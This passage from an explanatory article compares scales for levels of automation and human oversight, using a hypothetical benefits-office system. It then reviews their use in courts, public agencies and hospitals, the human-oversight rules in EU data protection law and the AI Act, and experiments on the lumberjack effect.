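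Ruscio and colleagues also point out that a scale with a single dimension has no clear level for a system that automates the choice much more than the action. Suppose the software's decision is binding, but the officer has to write and post the letter. None of the ten levels fits, because the human still makes the choice at levels 2 to 4, and the computer carries it out from level 5 upwards.

### The four stages

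Some researchers apply the ten levels to every stage, as *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) does to assess software for executive coaching. But most of the ten levels describe choices, so "suggests one option" means little when a computer is fetching a payroll record. The levels in the GALA framework have a separate description for each stage, which makes them easier to use here.

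The first two ratings are the same in all four versions. Acquisition is rated 4 because the officer can see the criteria for collecting records but can't change them. Analysis is rated 5 because the formula is hidden. The officer sees the resulting score, but Ruscio and colleagues also give a 5 for analysis to a tool that shows air traffic controllers the best order for aircraft to land. Their full profile for that tool is 3, 5, 2, 0, which is close to the draft version except that the controllers themselves give pilots the instructions.

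For selection, the score version is at 0 because the officer thinks of the possible decisions and chooses one. The draft version is at 2, where the system picks an option and a person confirms it or chooses another. The one-day version is at 3 only if the officer has the "adequate time to veto" that the definition requires. If 90 seconds is too short, the version fits neither level 3 nor level 4, because at level 4 the operator only learns of the decision. The selective version is at 4 for the decisions it reports and 5 for the rest.

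The ratings for carrying out the decision depend on who sends the letter. In the score version, the officer sends it without the software's help, which is level 0. In the draft version, the software sends it once the officer starts the process, which is level 2. The one-day version is level 4 because the software starts by itself but the officer can watch the print queue and intervene. The selective version is level 5 because the letter has gone before the officer hears anything.

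### The triples

In the score version, the officer opens claims in the order they arrive, so the moderator is at 2. The decider is also at 2 because only the officer can decide. The generator is harder to rate because the software does much of the analysis, but the officer still has to turn the score into a decision. The closest precedent is the missile-planning interface that sorted data and warned about mismatches, which Cummings and Bruni rated 1.

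The draft version scores -1 for moderator because the software lines up the claims but the officer sets the pace. It scores -2 for generator because the software drafts the whole decision, and 2 for decider because no decision takes effect without a signature.

In the one-day version, the deadline passes whether or not the officer is at their desk, so the moderator is at -2. The software again produces the decision alone, and only the officer can veto it. The triple, (-2, -2, 1), is the same as the Patriot missile system's, although the officer has a day to object instead of 15 seconds.

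The selective version is at -2 for all three roles. Its reports arrive too late to affect the decisions they describe.

### The human's position

The catalogue has four levels. Under human control, a person decides or takes the next step using the software's output. In the loop, the software can't finish without a person's confirmation. On the loop, it can work almost alone under normal conditions. Out of the loop, it works alone even when something goes wrong. The catalogue lists decision support as an example of human control, so this scale covers the bare score. The draft version fits well in the loop, and the one-day version fits well on the loop.

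The selective version is harder to place. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* classifies a fraud detector as on the loop if people can override its decisions afterwards, and out of the loop if they can't. If the officer has the right to cancel any investigation, the whole version is on the loop in terms of formal control. But the officer can cancel only the investigations they know about, so the unreported ones are out of the loop in terms of effective control.

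### Systems that share one rating but not another

Suppose the office changes the draft version so that the officer picks a claim, tells the software which records to ignore, and uses the software to edit the decision before signing. The software still sends the letter only after approval, so both designs are at level 5, but the new one is at (2, 0, 2) instead of (-1, -2, 2). An officer who has worked through the records is more likely to notice if one belongs to someone else with the same name.

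The opposite happens if the selective version starts to report every letter it sends. It moves from level 9 to level 7, but the decider stays at -2 because the officer still can't stop a letter. The reports could be useful, though. If 40 letters in one day went to people who had just moved house, the officer could have the software corrected before the next day's claims. The decider rating doesn't reflect this because it covers only the decision at hand.

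### Why the ratings don't convert or average

No table can convert between levels and triples, because in these examples level 5 can correspond to (-1, -2, 2) or (2, 0, 2), and (-2, -2, -2) can correspond to any level from 7 to 10.

The two scales can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose the decision that the officer and the software worked on together now takes effect after a day unless the officer objects. This design is at level 6 of the ten levels, one above the draft version, so it is more automated on that scale. But its generator is at 0, while the draft version's is at -2, so it is less automated in how the decision gets made.

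Ratings of automation don't convert into ratings of human influence either, as the translation agency example showed. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticises the ten levels for representing only situations where more automation means less human control.

Averages also fail to show who makes the decision. The score version's profile of 4, 5, 0, 0 has an average of 2.25. If the officer instead read the records and filled in a checklist by hand, and the software then applied a rule, sent the letter and told the officer what it decided, the profile would be 0, 0, 4, 5, with the same average. The officer makes every decision in the first system and none in the second. Triples have the same problem, since (2, 0, -2) and (-2, 0, 2) both average 0 even though the human has the final decision only in the second.

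### Why two raters may disagree

Raters may have different decisions in mind. The selective version is at level 9 for opening an investigation. But if the decision is whether to stop someone's benefit, the software only chooses whom to investigate, and a human investigator may decide everything after that. A manager could call the software an aid to investigators and a claimant who has just received a letter could call it an automated decision, and both would be accurate.

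The table assumes that the draft version prepares a decision on all 300 claims. If it showed the officer only the 50 it selected for investigation, the officer would never see the 250 that get no letter, and the decision not to investigate them would be at level 10. *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) rates a lasting function, which is a larger unit than the single steps that Sheridan and Verplank rated, so raters trained on different approaches may disagree.

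Other pairs of scales disagree because one goes by the rules and the other by what people do. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, describes such a case among employers who used automated recruitment tools. Most considered the tools decision support, mainly because they believed people were meaningfully involved, but the regulator's evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making the decisions. The regulator's test is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

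The same dispute could arise over the draft version. If the officer signs 298 of 300 drafts unchanged, one rater might put the system at level 5 because the rules require a signature, and another at level 7 because the signature seems to make no difference. The signing rate alone can't settle this, since an attentive officer would also sign nearly every draft if the drafts were good. Averaging the two ratings to level 6 would be worse than choosing either, because level 6 is a veto with a deadline and the draft version has no deadline.

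Raters can also confuse automation with intelligence, which are separate in Riley's grid. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the top of Sheridan's scale as a fully intelligent entity, but the selective version would still be at level 9 even if its only rule were to investigate everyone who had moved twice in a year.

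Simmler and Frischknecht avoid this confusion by rating technical autonomy separately, also on five levels. A system's level depends on whether people can trace how it gets from input to output, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether it learns from experience, and whether it can take in data from new sources. A published list of risk points would be at level 1. A system that keeps learning and also gathers its own data from the internet would be at level 5.

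Even with these questions, raters can disagree about a system's level. Suppose the office's score comes from a machine-learning model that stopped learning before the office installed it. The same claim always gets the same score, but nobody can trace why. A rater who used the four questions would put the model at level 2. But Simmler and Frischknecht's example of level 4 is a system that uses a machine-learning algorithm, so a rater who relied on that example would put the model at level 4. Ruscio and colleagues report that experts have trouble telling levels apart in some frameworks, and they provide a decision tree to help raters use their own framework.

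### Which question each scale answers best

The ten levels are most useful for showing what happens if the officer does nothing: the claimant gets a letter in the one-day version but not in the draft version. The four-stage profile is better for finding where a mistake could have entered, because it separates a bad record from a bad formula or a bad choice. The triple helps to explain why an officer with the power to stop a mistake might miss it, since it includes who produced the decision and who kept the process moving. The scale of human positions is the coarsest of the four, but it quickly shows whether a person has to act before the claimant gets a letter.

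## Use in courts, public agencies and hospitals

Researchers had to change the scales when they carried them over from vehicles and control rooms to decisions about people. Carrying out a decision in a court or a benefits office usually means writing and sending a document, whereas in a vehicle it means moving something. The older scales also leave out who is accountable for a mistake, which a patient or a claimant will want to know.

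### Judges

Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, asked 269 people in Lithuania how much of a judge's work a computer should do. They divided the work into the four stages of a decision. Acquiring information meant finding the relevant laws, earlier rulings and arguments, and carrying out the decision meant writing and issuing the verdict. Each stage had a manual level and four levels of automation, similar to the levels NASA wrote for spacecraft.

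| Level | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The computer gathers and displays material and offers filters | It makes predictions, which the judge interprets | It ranks the options, but the judge's own ranking comes first | It acts after the judge approves |
| Intermediate | It also highlights what is relevant | It interprets the data while the judge keeps watch | It ranks the options and shows all results with reasons | It acts unless the judge vetoes in time |
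| High | It filters and prioritises what the judge sees | It shows its result only in certain situations | It shows a shorter ranking without reasons | It acts, informs the judge only if necessary, and allows a later override |
| Full | It shows the judge nothing | It shows the judge nothing | It shows the judge nothing | It acts with no human involvement |

For each of the four stages, people picked the level of automation they thought would best ensure the fairest verdict in most cases. Everyone answered the same questions about every stage, so this was an exploratory survey rather than a randomised experiment. Barysė and Sarel recruited people in May and June 2021 through a legal news site, emails, Facebook groups and a university for older people. About a fifth worked in law. Just over half had been to court, mostly as witnesses, litigants or legal representatives, and two were judges.

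The most common choice for acquiring information was the intermediate level, at 40%. Most often, people chose the low level for the other three stages, and only 17% to 21% chose intermediate. Responses for those three stages didn't differ significantly from one another. Barysė and Sarel conclude that people trust judges to apply their legal expertise but trust them less to gather the material. They also mention simpler explanations, such as people being used to search engines.

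The result is hard to interpret, though, because the levels don't match across the stages. An intermediate level for acquiring information only adds highlighting, while an intermediate level for carrying out a decision lets the computer issue a verdict unless the judge objects in time. Someone who wanted a judge to approve everything could reasonably pick intermediate for the first stage and low for the second, applying the same principle to both. The NASA team had warned that the same number means different things for different steps.

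The levels also combine automation with secrecy. At the full level, the computer hides its results from the judge in each of the first three stages, and no level describes a computer that does all the work and shows the judge all of it. A person who rejected the full level may therefore have objected to the secrecy.

Barysė and Sarel also calculated average levels, which treats the steps between levels as equal. By this measure, people chose automation about half a level lower for each later stage than for acquiring information. But the stage explained only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Adding their backgrounds and attitudes to technology raised this to 26%, so general attitudes seem to matter more than the stage.

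People who worked in law wanted 0.29 of a level even less automation of the last stage than others did. The sample included only about 53 of them and the standard error was 0.15, so the difference is of borderline statistical significance.

Based on the survey, Barysė and Sarel suggest that judges who want to keep public support could use technology more freely in the early stages. That may be good advice for appearances, but it is less clear that it would help produce fair verdicts, which the survey didn't measure. If the software fails to highlight an earlier ruling that helps a tenant, the judge may never read it, much as the trainee controllers missed conflicts that weren't on their list.

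### Officials and their biases

Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, links each level of automation to cognitive biases, which are systematic tendencies in thinking that can lead to bad decisions. The levels come from Simmler and Frischknecht, who rated technical autonomy as well as automation, which they divided into five levels. Their scale is shorter than the ten-level scale because it has no manual level, one level for systems that only offer options, and only two levels for machines that act without asking.

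| Level | What the machine does | Likely biases | Van Rooy's example | Some suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers options | Favouring the first option, or one that fits existing beliefs or a recent memory | Choosing between a park, a commercial centre and flats | Offer varied options and explain how the software produced them |
| 2 | Acts if a person approves | Overconfidence, automation bias | A new system for traffic lights | Explain the risks, train staff, get an independent check |
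| 3 | Acts unless a person vetoes | Leaving things as they are, avoiding blame for acting | Environmental rules that update automatically | Vary the default, require active confirmation of critical decisions |
| 4 | Acts, then informs people | Believing afterwards that the result was obvious, automation bias | A new vaccination strategy | Review decisions afterwards |
| 5 | Acts without informing anyone | Losing touch with how the system works | Automatic changes to interest rates | Publish performance reports, practise in simulations |

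Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong.

The table is a reasonable list of things to watch for, but Van Rooy collected no data to test it, and the paper matches biases to levels inconsistently. It later treats favouring the first option as a problem of level 2 instead of level 1, and overconfidence as a problem of level 3 instead of level 2.

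One remedy for the problems of level 3 is to require officials to confirm critical decisions before they take effect. The machine then no longer acts by default, so the system moves to level 2. This replaces management by exception with management by consent, and the agency now has to watch for the biases of level 2.

At level 3, knowing that an official prefers to leave things as they are doesn't tell the agency whether the official will veto the software's decision. Suppose the software is about to tighten a limit on river pollution. An official who dislikes intervening will let the new limit through, but one who dislikes change will veto it to keep the old limit.

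### When a decision counts as automated

Van Rooy gives the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme as real examples of level 5. Robodebt, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and often sent people a debt notice when the figures differed.

Robodebt could also be placed at level 2. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. But management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper check, so the scheme was close to full automation in practice.

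Boos (2024), in *Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts*, separates deciding that something is true from deciding what to do. An algorithm alone does only the first, for example by concluding that a student will probably graduate on time. Its result becomes part of an automated decision only if the organisation has a procedure that turns it into an action.

Boos illustrates this with software for awarding college scholarships, which an education office could use in four ways:

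| Type | In the example | Is the decision automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | The software compares the applicants and predicts who will graduate on time, and an official picks the winners | No |
| Suggesting | The software lists the winners, and an official approves or changes the list | Partly |
| Offloading | The software picks the winners and pays them unless an official intervenes | Partly |
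| Superseding | The software picks the winners and pays them, and no official can intervene | Fully |

Software that only prepares a decision doesn't count as making it, because the official still has to weigh the prediction against other things, such as interviews and letters. Software can also be preparing a decision when its result is complete but nobody has settled what should follow. If a program forecasts an earthquake, a seismologist may still have to choose between issuing safety instructions, protecting infrastructure and evacuating people.

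Whether a decision counts as fully automated doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is. Even a speed camera makes fully automated decisions if it applies a single limit and sends out fines. A sophisticated program that sorts customers into groups makes no fully automated decisions if nobody in the company acts on the groups. If an official chose who gets a payment, sending the money automatically doesn't make the decision fully automated.

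The legal scholar Rashida Richardson has proposed a broader definition, which covers software that aids government decisions as well as software that replaces them. Boos finds this too vague because it doesn't specify how much the software has to contribute. But the best definition may depend on its purpose. The broader one would work better for a public register of government software, since leaving out an influential risk score is probably worse than including a few harmless spreadsheets.

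Boos also holds that how people use a system matters more than how its designers meant them to use it. A system that suggests lists of winners hardly differs from full automation if an official approves every list without reading it, and it doesn't even prepare the decision if the official ignores every list. This view is sensible, but two officials with the same software can put it in different categories by using it differently, and the office can't be sure of the category when it buys the software.

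Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS recommends that the organisation presume the decision is automated and oversee the system as if it acted alone. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such human decisions, but it does not class all recommendation software as automated decision-making.

### Levels for clinical software

*Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) defines five levels of autonomy for hospitals and explains them by comparison with cars.

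| Level | What the AI does | In a car | In drug treatment | Who decides and is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The driver has no assistance | Standard care | Human |
| 1 | Suggests decisions | Satellite navigation suggests a route | Clinicians can see a recommended dose | Human |
| 2 | Makes decisions under constant human oversight | The car keeps to its lane while the driver's hands stay on the wheel | The AI changes doses while a doctor continually checks | Human |
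| 3 | Makes decisions and can call on a human | The car asks for help if it can't handle a situation | The AI changes doses and alerts someone if it is very uncertain | AI |
| 4 | Makes decisions with no human backup | The car has no controls for a driver | The AI changes doses with no human backup | AI |

The clinical levels don't correspond exactly to the driving levels. A clinical system at level 2 doesn't have to touch the patient, whereas a car at that level has to steer itself. A nurse could give each dose the AI chose, as long as an expert continuously reviewed the AI's output. At level 3 nobody is watching the AI, so it must also be able to detect when it might be wrong.

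Festor and colleagues assign level 1 to existing software that detects strokes in brain scans and alerts doctors, and level 2 to systems that control sedation during surgery. They doubt that level 4 would ever be desirable in healthcare. They stress that a level has meaning only for a particular task and setting, since an AI that mows a lawn badly does much less harm than one that drifts across a motorway.

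The last column is the weakest part of the scale. It treats whoever makes the final decision as responsible for it, but a patient can't sue a program. Listing "AI" in that column only rules out the person at the bedside. If an AI at level 3 gives a harmful dose, someone still has to work out whether the manufacturer, the hospital or a doctor should answer for it.

At level 2 the human is responsible for doses that the AI chose, which is fair only if the human can tell when a dose is wrong. Some of the same researchers had built the AI Clinician to guide the use of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure in sepsis, a severe infection in which organs fail. Doctors disagree about the right doses, and the effects appear at different times. A large volume of fluid may improve the circulation now and damage the kidneys hours or days later. Even a doctor who watches the monitor constantly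 might therefore see nothing to correct until it is too late. The doctor would be formally in control and responsible for the outcome, but perhaps without much effective control over it.

Lopes, Faria and Santos (2024) applied the ten levels to healthcare in *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, a review of 43 studies of software that predicts events or recommends actions. They could rate only 24 of these: three at level 4, ten at level 5 and eleven at level 7. They found no systems at levels 8 to 10 and concluded that autonomy had tended to increase over time.

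The levels in Lopes and colleagues' ratings don't mean the same as those on the original scale. They wrote three conditions for each level and required a system to meet at least one. One condition, access to data for evaluating the situation, is the same for every level from 2 to 10. The other two are the same across levels 7 to 10. One of these is that the software produces structured information about a clinical or organisational process.

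As a result, all eleven systems at level 7 were predictive, while the four systems that recommended actions were all at level 5. On the ten-level list, a bare prediction falls between levels 1 and 2, below any recommendation. The new conditions seem to measure how automatically a program produces information rather than how much authority it has over treatment. Only four of the 43 studies described a system that was fully in use, so the apparent rise in autonomy is poor evidence about who makes decisions in hospitals.

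### One program at two levels

In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI decide some cases alone, clinicians decide others alone, and clinicians handle the rest with AI support. They argue that keeping a clinician in charge of every case saves little time, and that AI advice may make diagnoses worse.

Their example is COBIx, a program that examines images of tissue from the large bowel. These samples make up about 10% of the tissue that laboratories receive, and roughly 30% to 40% of them are normal. COBIx classifies each sample as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal. The sorting would work like this:

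1. A quality check sends blurred images, inadequate samples and the wrong kinds of tissue to a pathologist.
2. Cases that COBIx can't assess also go to a pathologist. For example, a patient who has had a transplant may have a rare condition that the program never learned to detect.
3. If COBIx is confident that a sample is abnormal, a pathologist reviews it with the program's help.
4. If COBIx isn't confident, a pathologist reviews the sample and can ask for the prediction.
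5. If COBIx is confident that the sample is normal, it checks what the doctor saw during the endoscopy, the camera examination of the bowel. If that was normal too, COBIx can issue the report alone. If not, a pathologist reviews the case.

Earlier proposals relied mostly on the AI's confidence. Jia and colleagues also consider how serious a mistake would be, so even a confident finding of cancer goes to a pathologist.

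COBIx is at level 4 on the scale from Festor and colleagues for one sample, since no human can intervene before the report goes out, and at level 1 for the next. For the transplant patient it is at level 0. Someone rating the whole service might choose level 3, because the program passes uncertain cases to a human. A single level for COBIx would not show which patients get a human opinion.

The sorting is itself an automated decision, and possibly the most important one. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 samples and COBIx reports 250 of them without a pathologist. If its confidence in those cases averages 99% and is accurate, two or three of the reports will be wrong. The endoscopy check should reduce that number, but no pathologist will see the mistakes that remain, because pathologists have authority over only the other 750 samples.

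The savings may also be smaller than they look, because normal samples tend to be the quickest to review. If each of the 250 would have taken a pathologist two minutes and each of the others takes six, the AI removes 25% of the cases but only 10% of the work. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also worry that junior pathologists would see too few normal samples to learn from, and might start to diagnose disease where there is none.

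Some evidence supports the general idea. Jia and colleagues cite a retrospective study of breast cancer screening in which a similar division of cases improved sensitivity (the share of cancers found) by 2.6% and specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared) by 1.0%, compared with radiologists working alone. Usually one of these improves at the expense of the other. The three paths in COBIx are still a proposal, with no results yet.

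The proposal could also make responsibility fairer. Jia and colleagues use the term "liability sinks" for clinicians who take the blame for an AI's mistakes without being able to evaluate its output. On the AI-only path, no clinician approves the report, so nobody at the hospital would take the blame in this way. But clinicians at the manufacturer who audit the AI's reports could take it instead.

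### One line in data protection law

EU law divides decisions into far fewer categories than the scales do. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

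The main distinction is therefore between "solely" automated decisions and all others. Levels 7 to 10 of the ten-level list all count as solely automated, whether or not the computer informs the operator. Levels 2 to 5 fall outside that category, provided that the human has a real part in the decision.

Level 6 is harder to classify. In the one-day version of the benefits software, an officer who reads a file and lets the deadline pass has arguably made a decision, but one who never opened the file has not. The law could therefore treat two letters differently even though the same system sent them on the same day.

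In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU changed what counts as an automated decision, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency about the data behind her score. It gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the details secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

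The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's protection, because SCHUFA would escape the rules since it hadn't refused the loan, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The Court left it to the German court to check whether German law validly allowed this kind of scoring.

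On the scales, a credit score is only analysis, like the bare score in the benefits office. The Court gave more weight to effective than to formal control. It also looked at a different operator, since the agency's automated decision came before the bank's employee was involved.

The ruling leaves open how strongly the third party has to rely on the score. A high rate of agreement wouldn't settle the question, just as it wouldn't for the officer who signs nearly every draft.

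The European Commission has since proposed changing Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with the quality of human involvement. As enacted in 2024, it requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to:

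- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't usually prescribe a level of automation. A system that waits for approval could fail this requirement if the operator can't interpret its output. A system could also act first and still comply, if the operator can reverse the result before it does harm. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have each confirmed it, which amounts to management by consent.

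The EDPS paper, which doesn't interpret the law, lists four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. Operators need a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit their role. The ten-level list covers the first condition and a little of the second. It doesn't account for managers who punish overrides, or for targets like those at Robodebt, which gave staff a reason to approve notices they should have questioned.

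The EDPS suggests having operators record their own judgement before they see the computer's. It also suggests testing their attention with false alarms, as airport security does when it adds images of fictional threats to X-ray scans. These measures may make an operator's approval much more valuable, but a system that waits for approval stays at level 5 with or without them.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. An amendment to the AI Act, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems days before they were due to start. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as credit scoring, law enforcement and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless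 their design changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities.

Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that, despite the delay, organisations using high-risk systems must still make sure that the people overseeing them are competent. Until December 2027, though, a bank that scores loan applicants has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR but not with Article 14 of the AI Act.

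## Whether a level predicts how people perform

Engineers and researchers often use the scales to predict how well people will work with a machine. They usually expect a higher level of automation to improve performance while the machine works but worsen it when the machine fails, because operators who do less lose situation awareness and skill. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

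Suppose an air traffic controller handles 1,000 conflicts a year with the help of a program that fails in 20 of them. If the program only lists the conflicts, the controller mishandles 5% of the 980 ordinary ones and 20% of the 20 failures, or 53 in total. If the program also chooses the course changes, the controller mishandles only 1% of the ordinary conflicts but 60% of the failures, or about 22 in total.

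The more automated program prevents more than half of the mistakes, but it raises the number made during failures from 4 to 12. If a mistake during a failure does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the less automated program is safer. So even if the prediction is right, an engineer has to know how large both effects are before choosing a program.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge gave the classic explanation of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers often automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate, including taking over when the machine can't handle a situation. An operator who hasn't controlled the plant by hand for a year will be out of practice, and the plant will probably be behaving abnormally when they take over, so the job takes more skill than it used to.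 Operators of a highly automated plant may therefore need more training than they did before it was automated.

A person monitoring a computer will also find it hard to tell when a decision is wrong if engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than that person.

Endsley describes a related "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As engineers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable, operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. The effect depends on both the amount of automation and its reliability, but a level describes only the amount. Two autopilots that do the same work are at the same level, even if one hands control back to the pilot every week and the other does so once in five years. The pilot of the second will probably handle the takeover much worse.

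### An experiment with ten levels

Endsley and Kaber tested their own ten-level taxonomy in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Thirty people worked at various levels of automation on a simulated control task in which conditions kept changing. The automation failed several times, and the researchers measured how well people recovered, along with their ordinary performance, situation awareness and workload.

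People benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen option, but only while it worked. When the computer failed, those who had not been carrying out options themselves recovered less well, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

The results for generating options don't fit the prediction. People did significantly worse when they and the computer both generated options than when either did so alone. Both generate options at levels 4 to 6 of the taxonomy, so moving up from level 3 to these levels could make performance worse, and moving from them to level 7 could make it better. The naval officers in the missile-planning experiment, by contrast, did well when they shared the search with the computer.

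When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness, although awareness had been expected to fall. Their performance improved only slightly. Awareness may have improved because nobody had a second task, so people could spend the time they would have used to choose an option studying the display. In a busy control room, they might use that time to answer the phone instead.

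An engineer could learn more about likely performance from this experiment by knowing which functions a computer performs than by knowing its level.

### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested the lumberjack effect on a larger scale with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which they describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" is the degree of automation, Wickens's combined ranking of stages and levels. Each experiment had to compare at least two degrees of automation and measure performance on the automated task, along with either situation awareness or performance after an unexpected failure.

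For each experiment, the team ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation, ranked the results, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if a result always rises with the degree of automation, -1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no overall trend.

| Result | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
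| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | -0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload that operators report | 12 | -0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | -0.29 | 0.049 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but only the benefit for ordinary performance has strong support. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests, which are more common, would double the p-values to about 0.06 for the worse performance after failures and about 0.10 for the loss of awareness, so neither result would be statistically significant.

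Workload fell as automation increased in six of the individual experiments, rose in two, and showed no trend in four. The 1999 experiment was one of the two in which it rose. People in that experiment had a lower workload when the computer selected the option, but a single trend across ten levels can hide such a result.

The taus also don't show how large the effects were. Few of the experiments reported this, so the team ranked one result above another only if the difference was statistically significant, and otherwise treated them as tied. An improvement of 2% could count as much as one of 50%, and a real effect in a small experiment could count as a tie. An engineer choosing between the two programs for air traffic controllers couldn't get the necessary percentages from this meta-analysis.

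The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automating only the analysis with automating both the analysis and the choice of action. The average tau was 0.68 for ordinary performance and -0.90 for performance after a failure. People may recover fairly well if a computer only shows them what is happening, because choosing the action themselves keeps them involved. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and members of the meta-analysis team had worked on both.

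The team recommended keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a bad takeover would be a serious concern. They doubted the popular advice to aim for a medium level of automation, because every increase seemed to add some risk.

### Whether the effect appears in complex work

In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that most of this evidence came from students doing laboratory tasks. Only 4 of the 18 experiments used other participants: one used airline pilots, one used air traffic controllers, and two used military personnel. In one of the two military experiments, the task was outside the participants' expertise.

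With more automation, the pilots performed better, one military group performed worse, and the other military group and the controllers showed no trend. Only the controller experiment measured performance after a failure, and it found no trend there either. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels might predict performance in simple work, but see little evidence that they do in complex work.

Four experiments aren't enough to rule out the effect, though. One of the two military experiments had only six participants and the other had only three at each level, so both could easily have missed a moderate difference.

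*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported a more realistic test. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station. A computer system helped them follow operating procedures, and it had one manual version and three increasingly automated ones. In each scenario, a valve in the pressure relief system failed to close. Contrary to the prediction, the crews' situation awareness improved as automation increased. The level of automation had no significant effect on their workload or on how well they dealt with the failure.

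Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, for five reasons:

- The valve failed, but the system that guided the crews did not. A system that helps people manage faults, and keeps working, might well improve their performance.
- The measure of awareness asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
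- The operators themselves reported more trouble staying involved at higher degrees of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment didn't measure ordinary performance, so it couldn't compare the benefits of automation with the costs.

The objection about awareness is strong. The operators also answered the questions only after each scenario ended, when they may already have worked out what had gone wrong. The objection about numbers is weaker than it was, because Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70).

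The objection about the valve is harder to settle. When the valve stuck, the guidance system couldn't go on to the next step of the procedure, so the crew lost its help even though the software had no fault. Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers are confused about which failures are suitable for testing these predictions. Suppose ice blocks an aircraft's speed sensor and the autopilot responds correctly to the false reading. An engineer might say that only the sensor failed, but the pilot still has to take over from the autopilot.

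Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces, and note that aviation accident reports often cite these problems as possible causes. Such reports are good evidence that experienced crews can lose track of what an automated system is doing. They are weaker evidence that a higher level of automation makes this more likely, because they leave out the flights that automation kept safe.

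### Newer studies, and what they vary

Most research on partly automated cars varies the level by comparing partial automation with driving by hand, but the results are also inconsistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025) undertook a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because some studies had found that partial automation led to an unsuitable mental workload, while others had found a workload similar to that of manual driving. Some studies had also found that drivers looked away from the road much more, but not all studies agreed.

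Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, list four things that affect how much people depend on a decision aid: its reliability, the difficulty of the problem, its transparency, and its degree of automation. Their two experiments examined the first three and kept the degree of automation fixed.

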